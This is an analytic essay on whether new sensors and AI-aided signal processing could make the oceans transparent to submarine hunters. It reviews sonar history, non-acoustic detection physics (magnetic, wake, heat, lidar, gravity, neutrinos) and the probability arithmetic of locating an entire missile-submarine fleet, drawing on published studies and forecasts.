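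Patrol aircraft and attack submarines turned these rough contacts into tracks. The navy's *Sturgeon* class of attack submarines, in service from 1967, was quiet enough to follow Soviet submarines routinely. A *Sturgeon* stayed behind its target, where the target's own noise kept the target's sonar from hearing it. Some American crews followed a Soviet missile submarine for its entire patrol. If they lost it, SOSUS and aircraft could often find it again. In a later interview that Stefanick quotes, Admiral David Jeremiah, who had commanded the US Pacific Fleet, said of the Soviet missile submarines, "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were".

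The Soviet Union had no comparable ability to track American submarines. In a 1964 hearing, Congressman Robert Sikes objected that if submarine hunting worked as well as the navy believed, the American Polaris submarines must be in danger too. Rear Admiral E. B. Hooper replied that geography greatly favoured the United States. Soviet submarines had to pass through a few gaps to reach the open Atlantic, where the Americans could listen for them. Stefanick cites a CIA assessment that the Soviet Navy probably regarded trailing Western missile submarines as a "risky and unworkable scheme".

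The other asymmetry was in noise, which Cote traces to the Americans' habit of hunting their own submarines. When SOSUS picked up unwanted tones from American boats, engineers removed the cause, and the improved boats gave the listeners harder targets to practise on. Soviet designers had no comparable feedback. Soviet missile submarines were therefore very easy to detect in the same ocean where American ones were hard to find, because of engineering and geography rather than the properties of seawater.

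The American lead lasted about twenty years. In 1965 Robert Morse, an assistant secretary of the navy, had told Congress that there was "no real magic" in the technology and that the Soviet Union would eventually catch up. From 1973, Soviet Delta-class submarines carried missiles with a range of about 4,000 miles, so they no longer had to cross the American barriers and could patrol in defended waters near home, called bastions. The Victor III class, first deployed in 1978, was quieter than the US Navy expected. The Akula class followed in the mid-1980s, with propellers shaped on milling machines from the Japanese company Toshiba. The Akula's tones were weaker than its general hiss, so there was little for LOFAR to detect. One participant recalled that it took the entire navy to find a single Akula and stay in contact with it.

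Admiral Kinnard McKee, who ran the American naval reactor programme, predicted in 1986 that eventually "nobody will be able to find a submarine with anything". In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine, HMS *Vanguard* and *Le Triomphant*, collided in the Atlantic. Stefanick cites the accident as a sign of how hard nuclear submarines have become to detect, even for each other.

### Active sonar

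Quieting does not hide a submarine from active sonar, which emits its own sound and detects the echo. British escort ships relied on active sonar in the Second World War because passive listening had worked so poorly in the First. Cote (2000), in an earlier version of *The Third Battle*, recounts that a ship listening with hydrophones had to stop so that its own noise would not drown out the target, and even then its crew could tell only the target's direction. Active sonar also gives the distance, from the time the echo takes to return.

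Active sonar alerts the submarine, which hears the pulse, or ping, before the hunter hears the echo, and from much further away. If the sound loses 80 decibels on its way to the submarine, the echo loses another 80 on its way back, a factor of 100 million. A submarine well beyond the hunter's detection range can therefore still hear the ping, tell which direction it came from, and turn away. For this reason, attack submarines rarely ping.

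As with radar, a louder ping brings only a modest gain in range. It also produces louder echoes from the seabed and everything else in the water, and when those echoes are the main background, extra power does not help. Most active sonars use frequencies of 1,000 to 10,000 hertz, which seawater absorbs more strongly than the low tones of machinery. Stefanick reports that in the Yellow Sea a sonar at 10,000 hertz detects submarines at 3.5 to 5 kilometres, depending on the season and the sonar's depth. Lower frequencies carry further, and after the Akula appeared, the US Navy revived work on a powerful low-frequency active sonar that ships could tow.

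The hider can respond to active sonar by covering the hull with a material that absorbs sound, or by sending out sound that cancels part of the echo. The seeker can place the receivers away from the transmitter. The submarine then hears where the pings come from but not where the silent receivers are, so it doesn't know which way to turn. Pinging still reveals the transmitter's position, but this matters mainly when the transmitter is on a ship with a crew. A seeker with mature technology can instead use a cheap machine on the seabed, which its owner may not mind exposing.

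### Warming seas

Transmission loss depends on the temperature and salinity of the water, both of which are changing. *Climate Change and Military Power* compares average conditions in 1970–1999 with those projected for 2070–2099 under RCP 8.5, a scenario of high greenhouse gas emissions. The study calculated the speed of sound at each depth in six deep-water areas from a climate model's temperatures and salinities, then used the acoustic program BELLHOP to trace how sound would spread. For passive sonar, it assumed a 100-hertz source and a listener able to detect the sound after a loss of up to 80 decibels. The table gives some of the resulting maximum detection ranges.

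| Area | Submarine's depth | 1970–1999 | 2070–2099 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic near the Bay of Biscay | 100 m | 10 km | almost 100 km |
| Atlantic near the Bay of Biscay | 200 m | 60 km | under 20 km |
| Atlantic near the Bay of Biscay | 300 m | 35 km | under 20 km |
| Greenland Sea | 300 m | 60 km | just over 20 km |
| Sea of Japan | 100 m | 10 km | 45 km |

In the Philippine Sea, detection ranges shrank by 20 to 30%, for example from 10 to 7 kilometres. They did not change significantly near Tenerife or in the South China Sea. Active sonar also lost range in most cases, by up to 90% in the Sea of Japan for sound that reaches the submarine indirectly.

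Ranges mostly shrink because the sea warms from the top. Sound travels faster in warm water and bends away from it, so more of it turns downwards and leaves a zone of near silence that a sonar near the surface cannot reach. The study concludes that submarines near the Bay of Biscay would go deeper and become much harder to find, but its figures support this only in part. A submarine there used to be safest at 100 metres, where a sonar near the surface could detect it from 10 kilometres. In the warmer sea it would be safest at 200 or 300 metres, where the range is somewhere under 20 kilometres, so a captain who chooses the best depth may gain nothing from the warming.

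The study also uses the highest-emission scenario and holds noise and technology constant. Cutting the detection range from 60 to 20 kilometres has the same effect as quieting a submarine by about 10 decibels, if sound spreads evenly in all directions. According to the open-source figures, Soviet and Russian designers quieted their submarines by 40 to 60 decibels between the 1970s and the 2010s.

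### What machine learning adds

Scientific American describes an experiment in which researchers recorded cargo ships off California with 28 hydrophones and trained a program on the recordings and the ships' GPS positions. The program then located ships in new recordings very accurately. But cargo ships are loud and report their positions. A navy has few recordings of an enemy's missile submarines at patrol speed, and still fewer with known positions. The US Navy built its library of Soviet submarine sounds largely by following the submarines, which is no longer easy.

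Some forecasts are much bolder. Asia Times reports a prediction that AI could make the oceans transparent by the mid-2030s, and cites Chinese articles claiming that an AI-driven system would cut enemy submarines' chance of survival to 5%. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal, writing for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, object that such a system would need many layers of connected active and passive sensors and probably a lot of data on the targets' signatures.

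Sanchez also examined quantum sensors, space-based sensors and advanced acoustics, and concluded that only AI applied to passive sonar helps the seeker. He calls that gain "evolutionary rather than revolutionary".

The sonar equation supports that judgement. Software can raise the processing gain, but it cannot change how much sound the submarine makes, how much the sea weakens it or how loud the background is. A learning program might follow a tone that drifts as the submarine turns, or recognise a whale that a simple threshold would report as a target. But to hear the 95-decibel submarine as far away as the 160-decibel one, it would need 65 decibels of extra gain, a factor of about three million. If one second of sound was enough to detect the louder submarine, even a perfect program using the same hydrophones at the same distance would need five weeks to detect the quieter one, assuming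 it knew the exact waveform and the sea never distorted it. If the sound were a hiss, the program would need about 300,000 years.

Smaller gains still help a seeker with many sensors, because 6 decibels from better software would double each sensor's range and cut the number of sensors needed to a quarter. An intelligent seeker would gain most by placing sensors closer to the submarine, since transmission loss is 65 decibels lower at 100 metres than at 180 kilometres. Getting sensors that close depends on manufacturing and cost, so Sanchez's finding about signal processing does not rule it out at technological maturity.

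A submarine's crew can use the same software to monitor their own hull continuously. In the 1960s SOSUS revealed worn machinery on American submarines that needed quieting. The software could detect a failing bearing within minutes, before an enemy had collected enough of its sound to recognise it.

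## Finding a submarine without sound

A completely silent submarine would still be a steel hull about 170 metres long with a reactor inside. The steel distorts the Earth's magnetic field, the moving hull disturbs the water, and the reactor gives off heat and neutrinos. A seeker can look for any of these effects, shine a laser into the sea, or measure tiny changes in gravity.

### The magnetic field

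The Earth's field magnetises a steel hull, which then acts like a large, weak bar magnet. At a distance of several hull lengths, the strength of its field is roughly

*B* = 10⁻⁷ × *M*/*r*³

*B* is in teslas, *r* is the distance in metres, and *M* is the magnetic moment, the strength of the magnet in ampere square metres (A·m²). A submarine with a moment of one million A·m² has a field of about 100 picotesla (trillionths of a tesla) one kilometre away, or two millionths of the Earth's own field. Seawater barely weakens a signal that changes this slowly, so an aircraft can measure it from above, but the aircraft's height and the submarine's depth both add to the distance.

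A submarine's magnetic field falls with the cube of distance, so a sensor a thousand times as sensitive has only ten times the range. Krelina (2021), in *Quantum Technology for Military Applications*, puts the range of current airborne detectors at hundreds of metres and reports an estimate of 6 kilometres for SQUIDs, superconducting magnetometers that need extreme cooling. Stefanick puts magnetic detection at about 1,000 metres. David Stupples, a professor of electrical and electronic engineering, writes in Asia Times that quantum magnetometers could in theory detect a hull tens of kilometres away. The table compares these ranges for the submarine in the example.

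| Range | Field at that range | Sensitivity needed, compared with 600 m | Fixed sensors for 10 million km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 m | 460 picotesla | 1 | 8.8 million |
| 1 km | 100 picotesla | 4.6 times | 3.2 million |
| 6 km | 0.46 picotesla | 1,000 times | 88,000 |
| 30 km | 0.0037 picotesla | 125,000 times | 3,500 |

Sensors with nearly this sensitivity already exist. *Precision Magnetometers for Aerospace Applications* (Bennett, Vyhnalek and colleagues, 2021) lists a sensitivity of about 10 picotesla for a fluxgate, the standard magnetometer on spacecraft, when it averages for roughly a second. *Magnetic signature of vertically migrating aggregations in the ocean* (2022) lists a SQUID at 0.007 picotesla, which is about 1,400 times more sensitive. With no background magnetic noise, such a SQUID could detect the field at 30 kilometres within seconds.

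Salt water conducts electricity, so waves that move it through the Earth's magnetic field create small currents with magnetic fields of their own. *Quantifying the Advantage of Vector over Scalar Magnetic Sensor Networks* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that natural magnetic noise at sea is typically hundreds of picotesla. In 200 picotesla of noise, a SQUID can detect the submarine's field only within about 800 metres, no farther than a fluxgate can.

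To use the extra sensitivity, the seeker has to subtract the noise, for example by comparing several sensors and removing what they share. Reaching 6 kilometres means removing all but about 1/430 of the noise, and reaching 30 kilometres means removing all but 1/54,000. At 30 kilometres the submarine's field also changes very slowly, because a submarine at five knots takes about three hours to travel that far, and the natural field drifts in the meantime. Stupples gives no calculation of how to do this. Krelina, discussing the 6-kilometre estimate, says noise suppression is still improving and warns that real progress is hard to tell from propaganda in some Chinese announcements about quantum technology.

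An aircraft's own metal and electronics add noise to its magnetic measurements. *Remote Detection Optical Magnetometry* (2023) describes ways to reduce this noise, such as towing the sensor behind the aircraft or using a laser to measure the magnetic field in the air some distance away.

Li and colleagues simulated networks of 72 to 288 magnetometers spread over 3.5 by 3 kilometres of seabed. The target was a surface vessel with a magnetic moment of only 600 A·m², circling at 11 knots in water 24 metres deep. Some networks used scalar sensors, which measure only the strength of the field, and others used vector sensors, which also measure its direction. With 72 sensors 400 metres apart and 160 picotesla of noise, the scalar network lost the vessel or misplaced it by more than 200 metres in 85% of runs, while the vector network did so in 0.3%. When the noise doubled, the vector network failed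 in 12% of runs.

By the cube law, a submarine with a magnetic moment of one million A·m², about 1,700 times as large, would produce the same field at 12 times the distance. The sensors could then be about 4.7 kilometres apart and 280 metres below the hull, and about 440,000 of them would cover 10 million square kilometres. But the ocean is nearly four kilometres deep on average, so the seeker would have to hang most of them in mid-water, where they would sway. Tilting a vector sensor by a millionth of a radian causes an error of up to 50 picotesla in its measurement of the Earth's field. Li and colleagues acknowledge that keeping such errors small underwater is difficult, though a technologically mature seeker might solve this problem of engineering and cost.

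A navy can weaken a submarine's magnetic field by running currents through coils in the hull or by building with titanium, as the Soviet Union did for some attack submarines. This helps less than quieting. Halving the magnetic moment shortens the detection range by only about a fifth, so the searcher needs 59% more sensors. Halving the submarine's sound power doubles the number of sensors needed if the sound spreads evenly in all directions.

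A submarine also has an electric field, because its different metals and the salt water around them form a weak battery. Stefanick reports that this field stands out from natural noise only within tens of metres, so it is useful for triggering mines but of little use for searching an ocean.

### Wakes and radar satellites

Radar cannot reach a submerged submarine, but it can detect changes in the surface above or behind it. A submarine near the surface makes waves like those of a ship. As it goes deeper, the waves shrink by a factor of about

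exp(−*gh*/*U*²)

where *h* is its depth, *U* its speed and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. At 20 knots and a depth of 50 metres, the waves are about 1% as high as they would be if the submarine were just below the surface. At 100 metres they are about 0.01% as high. At five knots and 100 metres the factor is 10⁻⁶⁴, so there is no wave for any radar to find.

Water flowing around the hull also changes the height of the surface directly above. By a rough calculation, a missile submarine moving at five knots changes it by about a millimetre at a depth of 100 metres, which is a thousandth of the height of ordinary waves, and by less than a tenth of a millimetre at 300 metres.

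Internal waves are more promising for the seeker. In the sea, lighter water usually lies on heavier water, and a passing hull pushes these layers up and down. The disturbance travels along the layers as internal waves and can come near the surface some distance behind the submarine. There it causes weak currents that bunch up small ripples in some places and smooth them in others. A satellite with synthetic aperture radar, which combines echoes collected along its path into one detailed image, is sensitive to such ripples and works at night and through cloud.

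American and Soviet researchers have studied radar detection of submarine wakes since the 1970s. Stefanick cites a Chinese simulation in which radar could pick out a wake in favourable conditions, but the chance fell sharply if the submarine was slow or deep or the wind was strong. It also fell when the radar's distance was large relative to its speed. The radar uses shifts in an echo's frequency to locate its source, but moving water also shifts the frequency. A patch of water moving at one metre per second towards a satellite 800 kilometres away appears in the image about 100 metres from its true position. Waves therefore blur a faint wake, and increasing the radar's resolution does not prevent this.

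The remaining background consists of wind waves, ship wakes and the sea's many natural internal waves. Stefanick finds no evidence that a radar satellite can reliably detect slow, deep missile submarines while keeping false alarms low. He thinks radar drones might find submarines that move fast in shallow water, such as American attack submarines hunting in the Yellow Sea. Such drones would help a navy defend its missile submarines against attack submarines.

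In the blog post *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, pimpale is more optimistic about detection. He considers wakes and heat highly promising because progress depends mainly on signal processing and a better understanding of the ocean, and AI could speed up both. That may be true of internal waves, where the seeker has to tell one faint pattern from many natural ones, but it cannot be true of the surface waves of a slow, deep submarine, because processing cannot recover a signal that never reached the surface.

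pimpale expects that the United States or China could have continuous radar coverage by 2030, so launching enough satellites is probably not the main difficulty. He suggests that Starlink satellites could secretly serve as receivers if something else supplied the powerful radar pulses. None of these satellites could detect a wake under sea ice.

### Heat in the water

Suppose a submarine's reactor releases 100 megawatts of waste heat into the water that the hull passes through. At five knots, a hull 13 metres wide passes through about 340 cubic metres of water a second, so the heat warms that water by

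100 MW ÷ (340 m³/s × 4.1 MJ/m³ per K) ≈ 0.07 K

This is before the wake mixes with the surrounding water. If the wake spreads to ten times the hull's width, the warming falls to 0.0007 K.

A submarine at five knots would normally release less heat than that. The power needed for propulsion rises roughly with the cube of speed, so a submarine that needs 100 megawatts at 20 knots needs less than 2 megawatts at five knots, plus whatever its electrical equipment uses. If the total is 10 megawatts, the initial warming is only 0.007 K.

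Little of this heat reaches the surface. Warm water rises only until it meets water of the same density. In a layer where the sea warms by 0.02 K per metre towards the surface, water heated by 0.07 K rises about 3.5 metres. The submarine may change the temperature more by stirring the sea than by heating it, because in such a layer the water at the top of the hull is 0.26 K warmer than the water at the bottom.

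An infrared satellite measures the temperature of only the top fraction of a millimetre of the sea, where natural variations are far larger than any a deep submarine would cause. A drone that crosses the submarine's wake underwater has a better chance of detecting its heat. Stefanick notes that variations in temperature and salinity could help a pursuer follow a submarine, but the pursuer has to find the wake first.

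### Laser light

A lidar sends a short laser pulse into the sea and times the light that comes back. Seawater is most transparent to blue-green light, but even in clear ocean water such light loses about 3% of its strength with each metre. Light that returns from a depth of *z* metres has crossed the water twice, so the share that survives is about

exp(−0.06*z*)

That is 0.25% at 100 metres, six millionths at 200 metres and about one part in 10¹³ at 500 metres.

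pimpale reports that lidar can detect submarines down to 200 metres and that China is developing a version for 500. By the formula above, the deeper version would need about 66 million times as much light, or a receiver that much larger. Stefanick gives five joules as roughly the most energy a pulse from space can carry before it endangers people's eyes. Such a pulse contains about 10¹⁹ photons. If a dark hull reflects a tenth of the light that hits it, a telescope with a mirror of one square metre, 500 kilometres up, would collect about ten photons per pulse from a hull at 200 metres. From 500 metres it would collect one photon in about six million pulses, even ignoring losses in the air and at the surface.

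A drone 500 metres above the sea would collect a few hundred thousand times as many photons as the satellite. Because light weakens exponentially with depth in water, this would add only about 200 metres to the depth at which a submarine could be detected. Daylight and light that the water scatters back would reduce the gain, and the hider could choose a paint that reflects about as much light as the surrounding water.

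Searching an ocean this way also takes many satellites. Stefanick calculates that a satellite moving at 7 kilometres a second would have to fire about 2,000 pulses a second to hit a hull ten metres wide three times. At one joule per pulse, the laser would need about 2 kilowatts. If each satellite sweeps a strip ten metres wide, it covers about 6,000 square kilometres a day. But because it circles the whole Earth, it spends only about 2% of its time over any given 10 million square kilometres of ocean. Covering that area once a day would therefore take more than 80,000 satellites, even without cloud, which covers 50 to 80% of the Taiwan Strait on average.

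pimpale replies that an attacker can wait for a clear day. That is realistic for one small sea, but submarines scattered over two oceans would rarely all be under clear skies at once. Any submarine that can dive well below 200 metres would be out of a satellite's reach anyway. More and cheaper satellites would solve the problem of cost, but the absorption of light by water is a law of nature.

Some of the concern about lidar comes from Guanlan, a Chinese ocean-science mission whose designers called it a step towards a "transparent ocean". Stefanick points out that Guanlan would measure the optical properties of the upper ocean, which doesn't require the dense sampling or frequent passes needed to hunt submarines.

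### Gravity

A missile submarine has a mass of roughly 20,000 tonnes, but it floats at a constant depth because it displaces the same mass of water. From a distance, its gravity therefore almost exactly matches that of the water it replaced.

A small difference in gravity remains because the submarine carries its heaviest parts low down to stay upright. This difference falls with the cube of distance, like a magnet's field. If the submarine's centre of mass is half a metre below the centre of the displaced water, the difference at 100 metres is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ metres per second squared. Krelina gives the precision of gravity sensors outside the laboratory as about 10⁻⁸ metres per second squared, enough to detect the submarine at about 50 metres. A sensor a thousand times better would detect it at about 500 metres if there were no background noise in the measurements.

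The sea limits what a gravity sensor could do. A one-centimetre rise in water level over a wide area changes the gravity below it by about three times as much as a submarine 100 metres away would. Krelina puts the resolution of gravity sensors at about 5 kilometres from an aircraft and 100 kilometres from orbit, which is too coarse to separate small objects. Stefanick sees no clear advantage over magnetic sensors. The main obstacle is the cancellation between the submarine's mass and that of the water it displaces, which better sensors can't change.

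### Neutrinos

Neutrinos are particles with almost no mass. A nuclear reactor gives off huge numbers of them (strictly, antineutrinos). They rarely interact with anything, so no shield can stop them and a detector catches very few.

The usual detector is a large tank of water or scintillator, a liquid that glows when a charged particle passes through it. Occasionally a neutrino hits a proton and turns it into a neutron and a positron. The positron produces a flash of light at once, and the neutron produces another about 100 microseconds later, when a nucleus captures it. This pair of flashes distinguishes real events from most of the background. Cosmic rays can produce similar pairs, so detectors work best deep underwater or underground.

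Hallsjö (2026), in *Locating nuclear-powered submarines with antineutrinos*, gives a formula for the signal from a passing submarine. For a water detector, it implies that

events per day ≈ 87 × (*P*/100 MW) × (*m*/1,000 tonnes) ÷ *r*²

where *P* is the reactor's thermal power, *m* the mass of water and *r* the distance in kilometres. Other studies give similar results. *Far Field Monitoring of Rogue Nuclear Activity* calculates about 3,000 events a year for a 100-megawatt reactor 100 kilometres from a million-tonne detector, and the formula gives about 3,200. For a 10-megawatt reactor 800 kilometres from a detector of that size, Bernstein, Baldwin and colleagues (2009), in *Nuclear Security Applications of Antineutrino Detectors*, estimate about five events a year, as does the formula.

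A detector can take a year to find a secret reactor on land, but a submarine soon moves away. Hallsjö therefore studied narrow passages. In his main example, a submarine with a 100-megawatt reactor passes through the Strait of Gibraltar at 18 knots, about 3 kilometres from a 20,000-tonne detector placed 300 metres deep. Over six hours, the detector would register an average of 1.6 events from the submarine and 0.1 from the background. If two events trigger the alarm, the detector has a 51% chance of detecting the submarine and a 0.55% chance of a false alarm in each six-hour period, or about one false alarm every 45 days. Three detectors in a line would perform much better.

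The submarine could also slow down. At five knots, propulsion needs so little power that Hallsjö's simplest model predicts only 0.13 events. If the submarine's electrical equipment keeps the reactor at 10 megawatts, the figure is about 0.8, but the passage takes 22 hours, so the background rises to 0.4. Hallsjö calls his results an upper bound because he assumes that the submarine does not try to avoid detection. He estimates that matching the Gibraltar performance across the 800-kilometre gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom would take about 133 detectors with a total mass of 2.7 million tonnes.

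Finding a submarine in the open ocean would take a far larger detector. Suppose the seeker wants to record ten neutrino events in an hour from a submarine whose reactor runs at 10 megawatts. At a distance of 10 kilometres, the detector would need about 2.8 million tonnes of water, which would fill a cube 140 metres across. At 100 kilometres, it would need 276 million tonnes, a cube 650 metres across. Super-Kamiokande, a large neutrino detector in Japan, contains 50,000 tonnes.

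Because the signal falls with the square of distance, the total mass needed to cover an ocean is the same whether the seeker builds a few large detectors or many small ones. For 10 million square kilometres, it is about 88 billion tonnes, or 88 cubic kilometres of water full of light sensors. Smaller detectors are still better because they pick up less background while the seeker waits for a nearby submarine. A 276-million-tonne detector would register more events from one ordinary power station 1,000 kilometres away than from the submarine.

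The direction neutrinos come from is also hard to measure. Bernstein and colleagues report that an experiment at the Chooz reactor in France measured it to within about 20 degrees, for a source whose position was already known. At 100 kilometres, that error is about 36 kilometres, so the seeker would have to compare neutrino rates at several detectors to locate the submarine.

pimpale hopes for much smaller detectors, because an experiment has detected reactor neutrinos with a target of only 3 kilograms. It used a different reaction, in which a neutrino bounces off a whole nucleus. He writes that this could in theory improve on present detectors by a factor of 10,000. But by the standard formula for the reaction, a kilogram of germanium is only about 20 times as likely as a kilogram of water to interact with a typical detectable reactor neutrino. The reaction also leaves just one faint signal,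 without the pair of flashes that helps to reject background. pimpale's other suggestion is to use a quantum effect called superradiance to make detectors smaller by many more orders of magnitude, but he acknowledges that nobody knows whether this is physically possible.

Unless such an effect exists, the main obstacle to neutrino detection is cost. A detector of 88 cubic kilometres is physically possible, and a civilization with vastly more industry than ours could build it. The hider could respond by running its reactors at lower power, since each halving doubles the detector mass the seeker needs. It could also use submarines without reactors. Bernstein and colleagues explain that nuclear material outside a working reactor gives off far too few neutrinos for a detector of any size to find, so the warheads on board a battery-powered submarine would not reveal it.

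## From finding one submarine to disarming a whole fleet

A navy that finds one submarine has not disarmed its enemy, because a second submarine can still retaliate. People who forecast a transparent ocean, in which navies could locate submarines reliably enough to attack them, therefore need an argument that leads from better sensors to the loss of a whole fleet. It has four steps:

1. Sensors become more sensitive, cheaper and more numerous.
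2. AI combines their data into a single picture of the sea.
3. That picture shows where the submarines are.
4. An attacker who knows where they all are destroys them together.

Any of these steps can succeed without the next one following.

### The forecasts

The 2020 study by Bradbury and colleagues at the Australian National University looked about 30 years ahead. Williams (2020), one of its nine authors, explains in *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?* that a team from several disciplines considered both advances in detection and the hider's possible responses. Such a forecast can allow for sensors that nobody has designed yet, but it rests on the forecasters' judgement rather than a calculated detection range.

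David Stupples expects transparency sooner. He writes on the website of his university, City St George's, that by the 2030s the oceans may become as transparent to sensors as the skies became to radar. AI would combine signals from transmitters and receivers on ships, aircraft and uncrewed boats to locate submarines in real time. Satellites would flag anomalies for local sensors to check, and seabed fibre-optic cables might also serve as microphones. In the version published by UK Defence Journal, he adds that this vision "remains technically ambitious".

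The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2017 that acoustic sensors, big-data analysis and underwater drones all favour the attacker. pimpale, who summarises their case, notes that they did not analyse these technologies in depth.

pimpale's own 2026 study imagines a world between 2032 and 2038 in which either the United States or China has a significant lead in AI. The leading side's AI can do most computer programming but need not be superintelligent. No single sensor is decisive in this scenario. The attacker has to combine better sonar, wake and magnetic detection, satellites and large fleets of drones. pimpale estimates that a country with a sufficient lead could build such a system in two to four years, while a new class of submarine would take its rival five to seven years at best. Submarines could therefore be vulnerable for a time before better ones replaced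 them.

pimpale's dates depend on how fast AI improves. The study expects AI to automate much of software and design work in the mid-2030s. It cites a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, of how long a task AI can complete. If the trend in that measure continues, pimpale expects AI to complete multi-day tasks on its own in the early 2030s. This could happen sooner if AI speeds up its own development, which pimpale considers possible.

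But faster software does not speed up launches, factories and sea trials to the same extent. If these take up half of a programme's time, even instant research can only halve its length. pimpale accepts this limit and is least certain about how much AI would help turn a prototype into a mass-produced network, because much of the necessary knowledge exists only in experienced workers' heads.

### Finding every submarine at once

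If an attacker locates each submarine with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of locating all *n* of them is *p*ⁿ. With a 90% chance for each of ten submarines, the attacker locates all ten only 35% of the time.

| Chance of locating each submarine | All of 3 | All of 10 | At least 9 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 90% | 73% | 35% | 74% |
| 95% | 86% | 60% | 91% |
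| 99% | 97% | 90% | 99.6% |

The attacker also has to destroy each submarine it locates. If it has a 95% chance of locating each submarine and a 95% chance of destroying each one it locates, its chance of eliminating all ten is 36%.

The attacker could improve these odds by waiting to attack until it is tracking all ten submarines at once. If it tracks each one 90% of the time, this happens about a third of the time. To choose that moment, it has to know that all ten tracks are genuine. It can work out how many submarines are at sea by using satellites to count those in port, but this doesn't show whether a given track follows a submarine or a string of false alarms. If each track has a 95% chance of being genuine, the chance that all ten are is only 60%.

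The calculation also assumes that the attacker's successes are independent, which may be wrong. A new sensor might work against every submarine of a class or against none. If it had a 90% chance of working against them all, the attacker would have a 90% chance of locating all ten. A single technical surprise is therefore more dangerous to a fleet than gradual improvement that gives the same average chance of detection.

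An attacker who struck by surprise would have fewer submarines to find. In peacetime most missile submarines are in port, where missiles can destroy them, and pimpale expects only a handful to be at sea. A country with a single submarine on patrol gets no protection from numbers, and Asia Times calls such a force a potentially brittle deterrent. But a surprise attack would take months to prepare, and if the preparations leaked, the defender could send more submarines to sea.

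The positions must also be recent. By pimpale's figures, a one-megaton nuclear depth charge destroys a modern submarine within 2.25 miles (about 3.6 kilometres). A submarine at five knots travels that far in 23 minutes, and the weapon's flight takes up part of that time. Ten hours after the last contact, the submarine could be anywhere in an area about 650 times the area one depth charge covers. An attacker that searches for each submarine once a day therefore cannot destroy the fleet, even if every search succeeds.

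pimpale's answer is that the attacker can afford to miss a submarine if it has other ways to prevent or limit retaliation. One is missile defence. The study credits the United States with 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of hitting its target. If a surviving submarine fired 11 missiles with one warhead each, and the defence used four interceptors on each missile, it would have a 63% chance of stopping them all. pimpale therefore assumes a far larger defence, with about 100,000 interceptors in space.

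Another approach is to destroy the submarine when it starts to fire. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, points out that sonar or radar could detect a submarine when it launches its weapons. pimpale suggests that bombs kept in orbit could then reach it within minutes, after it had fired only one or two missiles.

The attacker might also block the order to retaliate. The United States sends such orders to submerged submarines by very-low-frequency radio. If the attacker destroyed the land stations, the United States would depend on aircraft that transmit at about 200 kilowatts, a ninth of the land stations' power, and the attacker could jam them. But some submarines can probably retaliate without a new order. British submarines carry letters from the prime minister for this purpose, so jamming might only delay retaliation.

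### What combining the data can add

Combining readings from several sensors makes a signal easier to detect. If the noise follows a bell curve and is independent from one sensor to the next, the detection indices of the readings add up, so ten equally informative readings give ten times the index of one. If the signal weakens with the square of distance, this extends the detection range by a factor of 3.2 for a known waveform and 1.8 for a hiss.

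Different kinds of sensor are rarely equally informative at the same distance. A submarine's magnetic field falls with the cube of distance, so the detection index of a magnetic reading falls with the sixth power. A magnetometer that can just detect a submarine at 600 metres gathers only a millionth as much evidence at 6 kilometres. At that distance, adding its readings to a hydrophone's improves detection by almost nothing, however good the program that combines them.

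Combining sensors helps more when a long-range sensor's data guides a short-range sensor's search, as Stupples proposes. But the sensors must communicate quickly, which is difficult underwater, and a loud acoustic message reveals its sender. Bruce Jones and David Victor develop this objection in Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026). According to the news digest *Media Monitor* (2026), they argue that underwater physics sharply limits AI-driven "kill webs", networks of connected devices that find and attack targets. They conclude that stealth will matter more than connectivity.

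Chinese military theorists favour such webs because they can reroute data when an enemy destroys a link. Asia Times reports that their planned network relies on seabed cables and on docking hubs where drones can recharge without surfacing. Cables avoid the difficulty of sending data through water, but an enemy can cut them. They are also much easier to lay and guard near home than in mid-ocean.

Stefanick writes that, besides communication, a tracking system needs sensors that observe often and make few errors, prior knowledge of how many targets there are, and freedom to send extra sensors to resolve doubtful contacts. A war would degrade all of these. He also finds that neural networks detect submarines best when engineers combine them with models of ocean physics, but that they still perform worse as the signal gets fainter. They improve most at fixed sites, mostly in a navy's own waters,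 where the navy can record the background for years and check the results against its own ships' movements.

Drones that follow submarines would avoid the need for a complete picture of the sea, but they would have to keep up for a whole patrol. Stefanick cites a calculation by China's Dalian Naval Academy that a large drone powered by hydrogen and oxygen could travel about 2,780 kilometres in twelve days at five knots (9.3 km/h). At ten knots it could travel only 560 kilometres, so a submarine moving at that speed could make it use up its fuel in little more than a day, though the submarine would make more noise.

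The drones would therefore have to work in relays, and since nobody would know the submarine's route, replacements would have to be stationed everywhere. If a drone can signal its replacement from 10 kilometres away, covering 10 million square kilometres takes about 100,000 drones. The number depends on how far a drone can signal without being detected, and Stefanick thinks even 10 kilometres would require a loud signal.

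He calls this scheme impractical, and it is for present navies. pimpale would extend the drones' endurance with small nuclear reactors or with generators powered by heat from radioactive decay. Stefanick replies that a reactor drone would need all the quieting of a modern submarine and cost nearly as much. These are limits of engineering and cost, so a technologically mature seeker might build 100,000 quiet drones with long endurance. The seeker would still have to send messages through the water without the submarine hearing them.

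### When the hunters are hunted

Stefanick mainly argues that a navy can use new sensors to protect its own submarines before an enemy can use those sensors to attack them. Russia and China keep their missile submarines in bastions. Russia's probably include the Barents and Kara Seas and the Sea of Okhotsk. China's probably include the Yellow Sea and parts of the East and South China Seas. Each country's bastions cover about 3 million square kilometres.

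In one of them, he works through an American hunt for five missile submarines, each patrolling a separate region of 600,000 square kilometres. The Americans know the regions' boundaries and send two attack submarines into each. The attack submarines move at 10 km/h and detect anything within 10 kilometres, with no false alarms, and nobody tries to stop them. Even so, they need about 180 days to have a 95% chance of finding a given missile submarine. The chance of finding all five is 77% in that time, and about 10% after 60 days. These are the chances of finding each submarine at some point in the hunt, so to know where all five were at once, the Americans would also have to follow each one they found until they had found the rest.

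The US Navy had 96 attack submarines in 1985 but 50 in 2022, so sending ten against Russia and ten against China would leave 40% of them unavailable for protecting carriers, sinking an invasion fleet or any other task. Stefanick concludes that the most plausible way to threaten a whole fleet of missile submarines is to follow each one continuously from the day it leaves port in peacetime.

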